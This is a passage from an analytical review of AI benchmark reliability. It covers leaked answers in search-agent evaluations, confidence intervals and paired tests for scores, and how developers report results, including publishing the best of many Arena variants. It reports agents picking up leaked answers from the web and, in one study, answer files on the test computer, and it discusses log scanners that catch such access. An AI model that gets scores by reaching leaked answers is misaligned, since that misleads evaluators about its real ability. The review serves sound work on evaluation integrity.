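The program flagged about 3.4% of the questions on Humanity's Last Exam for each agent, 1.0% to 1.2% on SimpleQA and 1.9% to 4.2% on GPQA. The paper's summary figure of about 3% for all three benchmarks is too high for SimpleQA. The rates depend heavily on the search tool. Agents from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic almost never retrieved a Hugging Face page.

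On Humanity's Last Exam, Perplexity's Sonar Deep Research scored about 20 points higher on flagged questions than on the rest. The flagged questions might have been easier, so the researchers reran them with Hugging Face blocked, and accuracy fell by about 15%. On GPQA, Sonar Deep Research did no better on flagged questions than on the rest, but it did worse on them once the site was blocked. The flagged GPQA questions were probably harder, which hid the benefit of the leaks.

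The effect of leaks on a total score is

inflation = r(a₁ − a₀)

where r is the share of questions with a leak, a₁ is the agent's accuracy on those questions with the leak, and a₀ is its accuracy on the same questions without it. If r is 3.4% and accuracy falls by 15 points without the leak, the inflation is about half a point. That is small, but Han and colleagues note that a difference of 1% can change the ranking on Humanity's Last Exam.

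Hugging Face may not be the only source of leaks. When the researchers limited the search to pages from before each benchmark's release, scores on Humanity's Last Exam and SimpleQA were lower than with unrestricted search. Some of the later pages may have copied or discussed the test questions, but others may have been ordinary sources, so the difference can't be attributed to leaks alone.

### Three grades of leak on medical tests

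An audit that looks for only one host site misses copies of a benchmark elsewhere, and it can count copies without answers as leaks. Wang and colleagues therefore separated three grades of leak in Tongyi DeepResearch's runs on six medical benchmarks.

The mildest form of leakage is *benchmark metadata leakage*, in which the search results include a link to the benchmark or to a site known for exam questions. A program detects it by matching web addresses against a list of keywords. In *question-context leakage*, a page contains the question's wording or its source but not the answer. A program finds the longest passage the page shares with the question and divides its length by the question's length. In *explicit answer leakage*, the page gives the question together with its correct answer. A language model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, judges whether a page does this.

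Wang and colleagues report accuracy only for the answer-leak detector. On part of Medbullets, a set of practice questions for medical licensing exams, every leak it flagged was real, and it found 83.3% of the leaks that people found. It flagged at most ten pages there, so the 83.3% is based on no more than a dozen leaks. On MedQA, which also comes from licensing exams, about 95% of the flagged leaks were real, but nobody checked for missed leaks. The metadata detector probably raises many false alarms. Its keywords include "question" and "test", so it would apparently flag an ordinary page with "blood-test" in its address.

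The last column of the table gives accuracy across all questions where the agent encountered a leaked answer. The other accuracy columns split the questions by whether the agent encountered benchmark metadata. All figures are percentages.

| Benchmark | Questions with a leaked answer | Accuracy without metadata | Accuracy with metadata | Accuracy with a leaked answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedQA | 2.7 | 92.8 | 88.0 | 97.1 |
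| MMLU (medical) | 7.7 | 94.2 | 95.7 | 97.6 |
| MedMCQA | 24.3 | 90.2 | 86.1 | 94.9 |
| MedXpertQA | 0.9 | 37.6 | 45.0 | 73.9 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (149 questions) | 2.0 | 20.8 | 29.2 | 100 |
| Medbullets | 3.0 | 74.4 | 80.0 | 88.9 |

An unusually high share of MedMCQA questions, 507 of 2,089 (24%), have leaked answers. Exam-preparation sites and forums have widely copied the questions, which come from Indian medical entrance exams.

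### Hard questions and long searches

Wang and colleagues assume that questions with and without a leak are about equally difficult, so any gap in accuracy is mainly due to the leak. Their MedQA results cast doubt on this. The agent got 88.03% right when it came across benchmark metadata and 92.78% when it didn't. Hard questions are a likelier cause of this gap than the metadata, because the agent may search longer on them and so have more chances to come across an exam site. Differences between questions could also explain why scores were higher with metadata on four of the other benchmarks.

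The headline finding that leaks inflate scores by up to 4% seems to rest on the same assumption. The figure matches the gap between the agent's 24.83% on all 149 questions from Humanity's Last Exam and its 20.78% on the 77 without metadata. But the agent encountered a leaked answer on only three of the 149 questions. Even if it would otherwise have got all three wrong, the leaked answers added at most 2 points to its score.

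Leaks may have added more than 4 points to the agent's score on MedMCQA. The agent answered 94.9% of the leaked questions correctly and about 84.7% of the others. If it would have scored 84.7% on the leaked questions without the leaks, they added about 2.5 points to its overall score. If it would have scored only 72.5%, its score on the whole benchmark without search, they added 5.4 points.

On MedXpertQA, a harder test with ten options per question, the agent got 16 of 22 questions right (72.73%) when it found metadata and a leaked answer, or 17 of 23 if we include a question on which it found all three grades of leak. This is an exception to Wang and colleagues' statement that accuracy exceeds 95% after an answer leak, however difficult the task. One reason an agent may fail after finding the answer is that websites sometimes list the options in a different order, so a leaked "C" can point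 to the wrong option.

The researchers' better evidence comes from comparing the agent's provisional answers before and after a leak in the same run, which holds the question fixed. On MedQA, the provisional answer was right in 3 of 39 cases before an answer leak and in 35 of 39 on the next turn. The researchers counted turns with no answer yet as wrong, which exaggerates the jump, but such a large change is still hard to explain without the leak.

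A leak matters much less if the model can already answer the question without search. Google's Gemini Deep Research visited pages containing both the question and the answer for 60 of the first 100 MedQA questions, but it scored 99% with search and 97% without.

### Planting correct and incorrect answers

Controlling what the agent finds avoids the difficulty problem. *Success Is Not Self-Explanatory* (Luo and Peng, July 2026) introduced AcquaBench, which runs the same model on the same question under three conditions. In the CLEAN condition, the agent can search only the documents the benchmark allows. In GOLD, one document also contains a sentence that gives the correct answer. In SHAM, that sentence instead gives an incorrect answer of the same type and about the same length.

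If an agent does better in GOLD than in CLEAN, the added sentence may have helped by giving the answer or only by drawing attention to a useful document. The SHAM sentence draws attention in the same way, so a gap between GOLD and SHAM must come from whether the planted answer is correct.

Each model tried 135 questions from HotpotQA, a benchmark whose questions combine facts from several Wikipedia passages, through four interfaces. The table gives the percentage of correct answers. One question asks who wrote the screenplay for Alain Resnais's second film. A model answered it incorrectly in CLEAN. In GOLD, the model found a sentence naming Alain Robbe-Grillet and answered correctly, and in SHAM it repeated the incorrect name.

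| Model | CLEAN | GOLD | SHAM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 53.0 | 70.9 | 45.0 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 67.0 | 83.9 | 60.0 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 72.0 | 83.3 | 64.3 |

GOLD scores are 19.1 to 25.9 points higher than SHAM scores, which is strong evidence that the models were using the planted answers. This gap overstates inflation because the incorrect answers in SHAM also pulled scores 7 or 8 points below CLEAN. The gain from CLEAN to GOLD, between 11.3 and 18.0 points, is closer to what leaks add when every question has one.

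Leaks can also hide a difference between models. The larger Qwen model scored 5.0 points higher than the smaller one in CLEAN but 0.6 points lower in GOLD, and that last gap could easily be due to chance. The smaller model had more to gain from the leak because it had more wrong answers to correct.

In a further experiment, Luo and Peng split the answer between two documents. One gave a code for the person a film was dedicated to, and the other matched the code to a name. GOLD still beat SHAM, by 11.8 points for Llama and 14.6 for the larger Qwen model. A simple detector that looks for one page matching both the question and the agent's answer had identified the single-page leaks very well, but it now tended to rate leaked runs as less suspicious than runs without leaks. The detector that Wang and colleagues used also requires the question and answer to appear together, so it would probably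 miss such leaks too. This experiment had only 36 questions, and the larger model's gain over CLEAN (4.2 points) was within the margin of error.

AcquaBench can't show how much leaks raised any published score, and Luo and Peng don't offer it as an estimate of how common leaks are. The models it tests are small and old. A stronger model might discount a single sentence or not need it, as with Gemini on MedQA.

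### How much leaks change published scores

Leaks can have little effect on a total score. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 reports that an improved check found three unintended solutions on BrowseComp that the original check had missed. Anthropic marked them wrong, and the score on the 1,266-question benchmark fell by 0.24 points, from 83.97% to 83.73%. A similar check on Humanity's Last Exam also found three more cases and lowered that score from 53.1% to 53.0%.

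Marking every leaked answer wrong can overcorrect. In a multi-agent version of BrowseComp, the new check for leaked answers flagged 11 solutions. Anthropic blocked the leaks and ran those questions again, and the system still got eight right. The score fell from 86.81% to 86.57%, whereas marking all 11 wrong would have lowered it by nearly 0.9 points.

These corrections cover only what the first check missed, so they don't show what the scores would have been with no checks. *Glasseek* (Pang, Su and colleagues, 2026) came closer to measuring that for five open search agents, apparently on BrowseComp. It found leaks in 2.1% to 11.2% of runs. Blocking the leaks, including answer files on the test computer, lowered overall scores by 0.1 to 5.1 points. The largest drop was for Agents-A1, which had leaks in 11.2% of its runs. Its accuracy on the leaked questions fell from 91.6% to 46.5%, which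 accounts for the 5.1-point drop in its overall score.

The five agents stayed in the same order, but Agents-A1 fell from 63.4% to 58.3%, below the researchers' own model at 61.6%. The researchers therefore had an interest in the result, though the arithmetic is consistent. Blocks also don't stop a model from giving answers it already knows, and GPT-5.5 could answer up to 28% of BrowseComp closed-book.

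### Missed leaks and false alarms

All of these estimates depend on finding the leaks. In *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks*, Mohl, Gardner-Challis and colleagues (2026) had two language models scan the logs of coding, security and customer service tests for improper access to answers, and compared the results with human judgements. GPT-5.4 caught 70% of the cases that people identified and cleared 84% of the other runs. Claude Sonnet 4.6 caught 42% and cleared 95%.

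At those rates, most flags are wrong when leaks are rare. Suppose 30 runs in 1,000 contain a leak. GPT-5.4 would catch 21 of them but also flag about 155 of the 970 clean runs, so only about one flag in eight would be right. Sonnet 4.6 would catch about 13 leaks and flag about 49 clean runs. Detecting an exact copy of a question and its answer is easier, which may be why the detector on the medical tests did so much better.

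Anthropic had people check every Claude Opus 4.6 run on Humanity's Last Exam that its scanner flagged. Anthropic's *System Card* (September 2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 describes a similar procedure, in which Anthropic blocks sources known to discuss the exam, has another Claude model review every log, and marks answers wrong when a leak is confirmed. Checking the flags removes false alarms but doesn't find leaks that the scanner missed.

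Wang and colleagues would prefer to give every agent the same closed collection of documents. This would prevent most leaks, provided someone has checked the collection for copies of the test. It would also make the test less like searching the open web, where an agent has to cope with far more irrelevant and unreliable pages.

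## Confidence intervals and what they leave out

Leaks during testing changed most published scores by a few points or less. Chance can change a score by just as much, because a benchmark contains only some of the questions its makers could have asked. Researchers describe this kind of variation with a *confidence interval*, a range calculated so that it would contain the true value in a stated share of repeated samples, usually 95%. Only 16.0% of the papers that Bean and colleagues reviewed reported uncertainty or statistical tests.

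### From one item to a whole benchmark

Suppose a model has a chance p of answering a randomly chosen item correctly, and gets 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise. Its average is p. With probability p its score is 1 − p above that average, and with probability 1 − p it is p below, so the variance (the average squared distance from the average) is

p(1 − p)² + (1 − p)p² = p(1 − p)

Variances of independent items add up, so the total over n items has variance np(1 − p). Dividing the total by n to get the average score divides the variance by n². The square root of the result is the *standard error*:

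SE = √(p(1 − p)/n)

By the central limit theorem, average scores on many independent items roughly follow a bell curve, and 95% of a bell curve lies within 1.96 standard errors of its centre. The 95% interval is therefore the score plus or minus 1.96 standard errors.

HumanEval, a test of Python programming, has 164 items. For a model that scores 90%, the standard error is √(0.9 × 0.1/164), or 2.3 points, and the 95% confidence interval is ±4.6 points. On MMLU, which has 14,042 items, the interval for the same score is ±0.5 points. Halving the interval requires four times as many items.

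### Questions that come in groups

The derivation assumed independent items. MMLU's questions come from 57 subjects, and a model that gets one virology question right is probably a little more likely to get the next one right. If each group has m items and scores within a group correlate at ρ, the variance grows by a factor of

1 + (m − 1)ρ

because each item now also varies together with the m − 1 others in its group. MMLU has about 246 questions per subject. With an illustrative correlation of only 0.05, the factor is about 13.3. The interval widens by the square root of that, from ±0.5 to ±1.8, and the 14,042 questions are worth about 1,060 independent ones. Writing more questions in the same subjects would hardly help, since even an unlimited number would be worth only 57/0.05, or 1,140. (The subjects also differ in size, which widens the interval further.)

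Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, measured the effect on real tests of Anthropic's models. DROP, a reading test, has 9,622 questions about 588 passages, and allowing for this grouping raised the standard error from 0.44 to 1.34 points. On another reading test, the standard error rose by only about a tenth. MGSM has 250 mathematics problems, each in ten languages, and its standard error rose from 0.86 to 1.62 points. By the formula above, this increase implies a correlation of about 0.28 between versions of the same problem, so the assumed value of 0.05 is far from extreme.

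### Two models on the same items

Suppose models A and B take the same 1,000 items, and A gets 850 right and B gets 820.

| | B right | B wrong |
|---|---|---|
| A right | 790 | 60 |
| A wrong | 30 | 120 |

If we treat the two scores as independent, the variance of their difference is the sum of their variances. The standard error is √(0.85 × 0.15/1,000 + 0.82 × 0.18/1,000), or 1.66 points, and A's lead is 3.0 ± 3.3 points. The interval includes zero, so the lead could be luck.

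But the models answered the same questions, and they got the same 790 right and the same 120 wrong. A *paired* comparison uses the difference on each item, which is 1 on the 60 items only A got right, −1 on the 30 only B got right, and 0 on the rest. The variance of these differences is 0.09 − 0.03² = 0.0891, so the standard error is √(0.0891/1,000), or 0.94 points. A's lead is 3.0 ± 1.9 points, and the interval now excludes zero.

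Checking whether two models' error bars overlap can therefore mislead readers. A's own interval (82.8% to 87.2%) overlaps with B's (79.6% to 84.4%), although the paired test clearly favours A.

Pairing helps more when the models tend to get the same items wrong. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) compared more than 100,000 pairs of models and found that, on many benchmarks, the standard error of the paired difference is about the same as that of a single model's score. For two models that score around 50% on HumanEval, pairing lowers the smallest statistically significant difference from 11 points to 8. Also averaging many answers to each question lowers it to between 2 and 4 points.

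A paired test needs each model's result on every item, so nobody can run one from two published totals. Miller therefore wants developers to publish the paired difference, its standard error and the correlation between the models' scores. In his invented example, a model called Galleon leads Dreadnought by 2.5 points on a mathematics test and trails by about 3 on each of HumanEval and MGSM. Only Galleon's lead is statistically significant, so Miller thinks a careful analyst would tend to favour Galleon, even though Dreadnought wins two of the three tests. That goes a little far. The interval on HumanEval runs from a 7.2-point lead for Dreadnought to a 1.0-point lead for Galleon, so Dreadnought could still be well ahead on that test.

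### These items, or items like them

A language model's score depends on which items are in the test and, because models often answer the same question differently on different attempts, on which answers it happens to give. The variances from these two sources add. For example, a model might always get 80 items right on a 100-item test and have an even chance on each of the other 20, for an expected score of 90%. The table gives 95% intervals in percentage points.

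| Runs averaged | For these 100 items | For items like them |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | ±4.4 | ±5.9 |
| 10 | ±1.4 | ±4.2 |
| No limit | 0 | ±3.9 |

The middle column covers only random variation in the model's answers, which rerunning the test can remove. The last column also covers random variation from the choice of items, which stays the same however many times the test is rerun.

Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026) name the two targets in *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, which NIST published as AI 800-3. *Benchmark accuracy* is performance on the fixed set of items, and *generalized accuracy* is performance on all potential items similar to them. The report applies the distinction to 22 models on three benchmarks. The usual formula (±5.9 in the example) is valid for generalized accuracy but too wide for benchmark accuracy. NIST's summary, *New Report*,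 notes that two models can differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy.

The right target depends on the purpose. Wang gives the example of a driving test with public questions, where the goal is to know those particular questions. Most claims about ability need generalized accuracy, but some published intervals don't measure the uncertainty in it. Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of 89 tasks that agents carry out by typing commands to a computer, bases its intervals on repeated runs of the same tasks. Wang calls this incorrect, but it would be fairer to say that the intervals are correct for accuracy on those 89 tasks, which interests few readers.

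Generalized accuracy requires someone to define the wider set of items. Miller's framework assumes that a benchmark's items are a random draw from a "hypothetical, infinite, unseen" population, but Bean and colleagues found that few benchmarks draw any of their items at random from a defined set. For the other benchmarks, "items like these" can only mean items that the same people would have produced by the same methods, and that set may be much narrower than the stated construct.

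The choice of wider set also determines whether MMLU's subjects count as groups. If the claim is about more questions in the same 57 subjects, ±0.5 is about right. If it is about academic knowledge in general, the subjects are themselves a sample, so the wider interval applies.

Keller and colleagues recommend a *mixed model*, which, like item response theory, estimates difficulty and ability together. It gives narrower intervals for generalized accuracy if its extra assumptions hold. It also separates variation between questions from variation between runs on the same question. Language models averaged roughly 83% on both a set of word problems about simple tables and a set of logical arguments to judge as valid or invalid. On the table problems, their results varied less between runs but more between questions. Extra runs would therefore reduce uncertainty more on the logic test, and extra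 questions would reduce it more on the table problems.

### How many runs and how many items

Grouped standard errors and paired comparisons are two of Miller's five recommendations. He also asks developers to report a standard error with every score, reduce random variation in the answers, and work out in advance whether a test is large enough to answer their question.

Testers can reduce the effect of luck in a model's answers by averaging several answers per question. In Miller's example, where the model's chance of success is spread evenly from 0 to 1 across the questions, averaging two answers cuts the score's variance by a third, four cut it by half, and no number can cut it by more than two thirds. For multiple-choice tests without written reasoning, testers can instead use the probability that the model assigns to the correct option, which removes the luck in the answers completely.

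Miller advises against lowering the *temperature*, the setting that controls how randomly a model picks its words, as a shortcut to reducing variance. At a temperature of zero, the model always gives its most likely answer. On a true-or-false test with the same even spread, this triples the variance between questions, from 1/12 to 1/4. That equals the total variance of a single answer at the normal setting (1/12 between questions plus 1/6 within them), so the tester gains nothing and can no longer reduce the variance by averaging repeated answers.

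For the size of a test, Miller's formula is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × V/δ²

where δ is the difference to detect and V is the variance of the paired differences. The two numbers set a 5% risk of a false alarm and an 80% chance of finding a real difference of that size. With δ = 0.03 and V = 1/9, the answer is 969, and he concludes that new benchmarks should have at least 1,000 questions.

That figure is too low for most tests, because V = 1/9 ignores random variation in a model's answers to the same question. With one answer per question and the variance of 1/6 per model that Miller uses elsewhere, V rises to 4/9 and the test needs about 3,900 questions. A benchmark with 89 tasks or 164 programming problems is far too small to detect a 3-point difference under either assumption, though averaging many answers per question would help if the two models were very similar.

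### When the bell curve fails

Benchmarks that experts must write are often small, but the central limit theorem describes large samples. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) argue in *Position* that researchers shouldn't rely on it with fewer than a few hundred items. Their clearest evidence comes from scores near 0 or 100 per cent. The table gives 95% intervals, in per cent, for a test of 20 items.

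| Correct answers | Usual formula | Wilson | Bayesian |
|---|---|---|---|
| 19 | 85 to 105 | 76 to 99 | 76 to 99 |
| 20 | 100 to 100 | 84 to 100 | 84 to 100 |

The usual formula gives an interval that includes 105% accuracy in the first row and one with zero width in the second, where all 20 answers are correct. It goes wrong because it estimates the variance from the observed score, and that estimate is zero when the score is perfect.

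The *Wilson interval* avoids this by asking which true accuracies p are compatible with the observed score s, using the variance that each p would imply. It contains every p for which

|s − p| ≤ 1.96√(p(1 − p)/n)

The Bayesian method first treats all accuracies from 0 to 1 as equally likely, then updates on the results and reports the middle 95% of the updated distribution. Strictly, this is a *credible interval*, a range that contains the true accuracy with 95% probability given the starting assumption. The method extends to grouped questions, paired comparisons between models, and metrics that aren't simple averages.

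Bowyer and colleagues simulated thousands of benchmarks with known true accuracies and counted how often each kind of interval contained the true accuracy. The usual 95% interval contained it 92.5% of the time with 100 items, and less often with fewer items. The Wilson and Bayesian intervals stayed close to 95%. The bootstrap, which resamples the observed results many times to see how much the average varies, also failed on small samples.

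This simulation somewhat favoured the Bayesian method, because it drew the true accuracies from the same uniform distribution that the method assumes. But the Wilson interval also did well without that assumption, and in further tests with other distributions the Bayesian intervals generally did no worse than the usual ones. After a later, broader set of simulations, Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, also recommends Wilson for a single score on a small test and warns against the bootstrap. For paired comparisons, however, he found that a correction by Bonett and Price was more dependable in the worst cases than the Bayesian method of Bowyer and colleagues. The correction adds one imaginary item to each of the two counts of disagreements before applying the usual formula.

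Bowyer and colleagues' dispute with Miller is narrow, because they accept the usual formula for benchmarks with thousands of items. For a 90% score on HumanEval, the Wilson interval runs from 84.5% to 93.7% and the usual interval from 85.4% to 94.6%, a difference of about one percentage point at each end. On all of MMLU, the difference would be negligible. The objection matters most for tests with a few dozen items and for small categories within larger tests, such as the FrontierMath categories that had fewer than three problems.

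### Uncertainty in a ranking

Many readers look only at a model's rank, which needs its own confidence interval. Neuhof and Benjamini (2026), in *Quantifying Ranking Uncertainty in LLM Benchmarks*, build one by running a paired test on every pair of models and correcting for the number of tests. If 3 of 14 other models are significantly better than a given model and 9 are significantly worse, the interval for its rank is 4th to 6th.

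They applied this to 15 models' answers to MMLU, using 100 questions from each of the 57 subjects and 100 wordings of the instructions, for a total of 570,000 answers per model. When they treated every answer as a separate observation, each model had its own rank and the order looked certain. When they averaged the answers within each subject and treated the 57 subjects as the observations, the intervals overlapped, and three models could have ranked fourth. The scores were the same in both analyses. The first analysis supports a claim about these particular questions and wordings, while the second supports a claim about new subjects.

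The wording of the instructions mattered much less. When Neuhof and Benjamini treated the 100 wordings as the observations, the order of the models again looked certain, even with only 57 wordings to match the number of subjects. A statistically certain order can still rest on gaps too small to matter. When they counted two models as different only if the gap exceeded 2 points, the ranks overlapped in all three analyses.

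The method could hardly separate the models in virology. Neuhof and Benjamini call such subjects uninformative and show how to drop them before ranking. But Gema and colleagues found most of the virology questions faulty, so the faulty questions may be hiding real differences in what the models know about virology. The rank intervals would be just as wide if there were no such differences.

### Prompts, judges and scaffolds

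Testers can vary conditions such as subjects and wordings. Other conditions usually stay fixed, and the interval then leaves out whatever difference they make. Messing (2026) studied this in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, using data from Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote on which of two models' answers they prefer. He had three language models judge 4,676 of these contests in place of people, each with five wordings of the instructions.

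Messing then computed ordinary 95% intervals from one judge and one wording at a time, and checked how often they contained the average over all 15 combinations. They did reasonably well with samples of 100 contests, but with 2,000 they contained that average only 78% of the time. Each judge leans slightly one way, and as the sample grows, the interval narrows around that judge's own average. Messing's intervals, which include the variation between judges and wordings, contained the overall average at least 95% of the time.

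He also reanalysed Terminal-Bench 2.0, where the published intervals separate 4 of 16 neighbouring pairs of models. Once he allowed for the choice of tasks and scaffold, the intervals overlapped for all 16. Overlap is only a rough guide to whether two models differ, as the paired example showed, but the published intervals clearly make the ranking look more certain than it is.

Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, studied scaffolds across 22 agent benchmarks. They measured the reliability of rankings from 0 to 1, where 1 means the ranking would stay the same under new conditions of the same kind. Rankings of complete systems, each a model in a fixed scaffold, scored between 0.935 and 0.994. Rankings of models alone, which should hold across scaffolds, scored between 0.148 and 0.841.

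More tasks can't close this gap. With an unlimited number of tasks, the reliability of a model ranking on one benchmark is

σ²_M / (σ²_M + σ²_MS/k)

where σ²_M is the variance in how good the models are, σ²_MS is the variance in how well particular models suit particular scaffolds, and k is the number of scaffolds. If the two variances are equal and the benchmark uses two scaffolds, reliability can't exceed 0.67. A third scaffold raises that limit to 0.75. In the data that Hardy and colleagues analysed, unlimited tasks would have added at most about 0.10. Nine of the benchmarks used only two or three scaffolds each, so the estimates for single benchmarks are themselves uncertain. They fit the results on ARC-AGI-3, though, where the choice of harness may decide which of the two best models ranks first.

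### A precise score for the wrong thing

Testers can make a confidence interval account for differences between judges, prompt wordings and scaffolds, because they can vary these and see how the scores change. But rerunning a test or drawing more items in the same way doesn't reveal a fault that all the runs and items share.

Confidence intervals do not account for wrong answer keys. On the original FrontierMath, errors in the key could have limited a model that solved every problem correctly to a score of about 58%. With 350 problems, the usual 95% confidence interval around that score runs from 53% to 63%, far below the model's true accuracy of 100%. Adding more problems with the same error rate would only narrow the interval around 58%.

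An estimated 6.49% of MMLU's questions are faulty. If a model scores 90%, its accuracy on the sound questions could be as low as 89.3% (if it matched the answer key on every faulty question) or as high as 96.2% (if it never did). That range is 7 points wide, while the confidence interval from sampling is 1 point wide. Both extremes are unlikely, but correcting the existing questions is a better first step toward an accurate figure than adding more.

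Leaked answers can make a confidence interval narrower as well as center it on the wrong score. A model that has memorized every answer gives the same answers on each run, so an interval based on reruns has zero width. An interval based on variation across questions doesn't reveal the problem either. A score of 85% on GSM8K has an interval of about ±2 points, but some models scored up to 8 points lower on GSM1k, its newly written counterpart.

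When a language model does the scoring, the usual confidence interval also doesn't account for the model's biases. Arawjo found that statistical tests on a judge's raw scores can produce false findings even when the judge agrees closely with people. For some common measures of agreement, the risk was highest when agreement was "almost perfect". A judge that scores long answers slightly too high can agree with people on nearly every item and still give an advantage to whichever model writes more. Researchers can correct for this if people also score a random selection of the items. If the judge's average is 80 on all the items, and people score the selection 5 points lower on average than the judge did, the corrected average is 75. The interval then has to include the uncertainty in that 5-point correction. The correction only removes bias relative to those people's scores, so any bias they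 share with the judge remains.

No such correction exists for a mislabelled construct. Messing acknowledges this limit of his method, giving the example of a toxicity benchmark that omits coded hate speech and so produces "precise and incomplete estimates". Testers could sample from several benchmarks for the same construct and treat the choice of benchmark as a source of variation, as Hardy and colleagues do for agents. The interval would then account for disagreement between the benchmarks, but not for anything they all omit.

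A narrow confidence interval doesn't show that a benchmark measures the intended ability. In the invented legal test, whose disputes come from a tenants' advice column, a program that can't read a lease and always prints "tenant" scores 90% on 100 disputes, with an interval of ±5.9 points. If the author collects 10,000 disputes from the same column, the interval shrinks to ±0.6. That interval is correct, but only for how often the program would name the right side in further disputes from that column.

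## How developers report benchmark results

Most people learn a model's scores from the developer's announcement, which may claim more than the test supports. Suppose a developer announces that its new model "leads in reasoning" because it solved 182 of 200 number puzzles and a rival solved 178. The developer discloses in the small print that only the new model could run code during the test.

This claim goes beyond the evidence in three ways. A lead of four puzzles could easily be luck, so the sample can't establish a real difference. The claim is about reasoning, which involves more than the number puzzles tested. It also attributes the result to the model alone, though the result depended on the model's scaffold too.

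### Which benchmarks companies highlight

Baack, Buschek and Bohacek (2026), in *Unsteady Metrics and Benchmarking Cultures of AI Model Builders*, studied 139 model releases from 2025 by 11 developers, including OpenAI, Google, Alibaba and DeepSeek. They read the main announcement of each release and recorded every benchmark it mentioned, 231 in all. They categorized each benchmark by what its creators claimed it measured. The categories are less certain than the counts because one researcher did the sorting and the other two reviewed it.

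Most of the benchmarks (63.2%) were used by only one developer, and 38.5% appeared in only one release. The most popular, the mathematics competition AIME 2025, appeared in 46.8% of announcements, and the fifteenth most popular in 16.0%. Readers therefore often have no common test for comparing two models. Some of this variety is harmless because the study covers image, audio and video generators as well as chatbots, and these need different tests.

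Developers also disagreed about what the same benchmark measures. LiveCodeBench describes itself as a test of coding, but only 53.7% of the releases that used it presented it that way. DeepSeek, Mistral and Z.ai sometimes listed it under "reasoning", and xAI moved it from "Coding" to "Cost-efficient Intelligence". Programming does require reasoning, but a new heading can make a score on the same test items look like evidence of a broader ability.

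During 2025, developers' announcements shifted from benchmarks of mathematics, coding and general knowledge towards benchmarks of agents that plan and use tools. Developers also relied more on their own tests. They reported results for their own models on 36 benchmarks that they had wholly or partly created, more than half of which dated from 2025.

Baack and colleagues conclude that the benchmarks in announcements serve more as "flexible narrative devices" than as standard measurements, and the shifting labels support this. But announcements don't show which tests a developer ran and left out, so the study is weaker evidence that companies hide bad results.

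### How many claims a reader can check

Mahule's *From Claims to Compliance*, a 2026 paper for the machine learning conference ICML, rated 412 individual claims about safety, evaluation and alignment. The claims came from 68 model cards on Hugging Face (documents that describe a model and its intended uses) and 24 reports from HELM, a Stanford project that runs many models through the same tests. On a three-point scale based on OECD policy, 38.1% of the claims were well supported, 20.1% were unsubstantiated and the rest were in between. Safety claims had the weakest support, with 26.3% well supported and 28.1% unsubstantiated.

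The scale measures whether a reader can verify a claim, so an unsubstantiated claim may still be true. Mahule gives an interval of 33.5% to 42.8% for the well-supported share, which is nearly the same as the usual formula gives for 412 independent claims. But the claims came from only 92 documents, and claims from the same document may not be independent, so the true uncertainty is probably larger.

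Chaudhury, in *From Claim to Check*, applied a stricter standard to a smaller sample, asking whether outsiders could validate a claim using only the information released with it. Of 61 claims in 16 documents from 12 developers, 21% met the standard. The main obstacles were ambiguous wording, incomplete descriptions of the evaluation and lack of access to what an outsider would need to repeat it. With so few claims, the figure could be off by ten percentage points either way.

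Formal evaluation reports have similar gaps. In *Audit Cards*, Staufer, Yang and colleagues (2025) scored 20 reports on advanced models, rating nine aspects of reporting from 0 to 2. The average was 0.86. The reports did fairly well on what the evaluators tested (1.25) and how (1.15), but badly on the evaluators' access and resources (0.35) and on who chose and paid the evaluators (0.15). Four Google DeepMind documents ranged from 0.56 to 1.44, so reporting varied a lot even within one company. The scores measure only disclosure, so a report on a badly run test could still score well.

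### Publishing the best of many variants

None of these ratings can account for results that a developer never published. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) studied this problem on Chatbot Arena, where people vote between two models' answers. Using records of 2 million contests, they found that some developers tested several private variants of a model and published a score only for the one they released. They counted 27 private variants from Meta leading up to its Llama 4 release and ten from Google. The NeurIPS version of the paper adds that the provider with 27 variants then placed second with the model it made public. Many of the researchers work at Cohere, which competes on the site.

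Choosing the best of several scores inflates the result even if the variants are equally good. Suppose a developer tests ten identical variants, and each score varies around the same true level in a bell curve. A single score has a 93.3% chance of being less than 1.5 standard errors above that level. The chance that all ten are is 0.933¹⁰, or 50%. So half the time, the best of the ten is at least 1.5 standard errors too high. The average excess, in standard errors, is

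E(n) = ∫ x · n φ(x) Φ(x)ⁿ⁻¹ dx

where n is the number of variants, φ is the height of the standard bell curve at x, and Φ is the share of the curve below x. This gives 0.56 for two variants, 1.54 for ten, 2.00 for 27 and 2.25 for 50.

Singh and colleagues entered two identical copies of one of Cohere's models. The copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, and four other models ranked between them. The interval around each score was about ±21 points, so the standard error was about 11. Chance could easily produce the 17-point gap, which means a developer could raise its score by entering several identical copies and publishing only the best result. With the same standard error, publishing the best of ten copies would add about 17 points on average, and the best of 27 would add about 22.

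In *Our Response*, Arena's operators answered that the effect is smaller than this and temporary. They estimated the gain at about 11 points after 50 tests with 3,000 votes. By the formula above, that implies a standard error of about 5 points, which is plausible with so many votes. New votes after release dilute the excess, so it halves in the combined score if a model collects as many votes after its release as before.

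The operators are also right about the paper's simulation. Singh and colleagues put the gain at about 100 points for 10 variants in one passage and about 50 points for 20 variants in another. *Feedback on Figure 7*, a technical reply in the Arena's defence, objects that the simulation mixes luck with real differences between variants. For luck alone to add 100 points with 10 variants, the standard error would have to be about 65 points, six times the standard error in Cohere's experiment.

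If the variants really differ, the developer has found a better one, and Arena argues that a good benchmark should help developers do this. But that variant is better at winning votes on Arena, and may not be better at anything else. When Singh and colleagues raised the share of Arena data in a model's training from zero to 70%, its win rate on a related test, ArenaHard, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, with limited benefit on other tasks. Arena objects that ArenaHard uses 500 fixed prompts and a language model as judge, so the result may not carry over to human votes. This limits what the experiment shows about Arena's own scores, but developers could still be choosing variants that win more votes without being better at other tasks.

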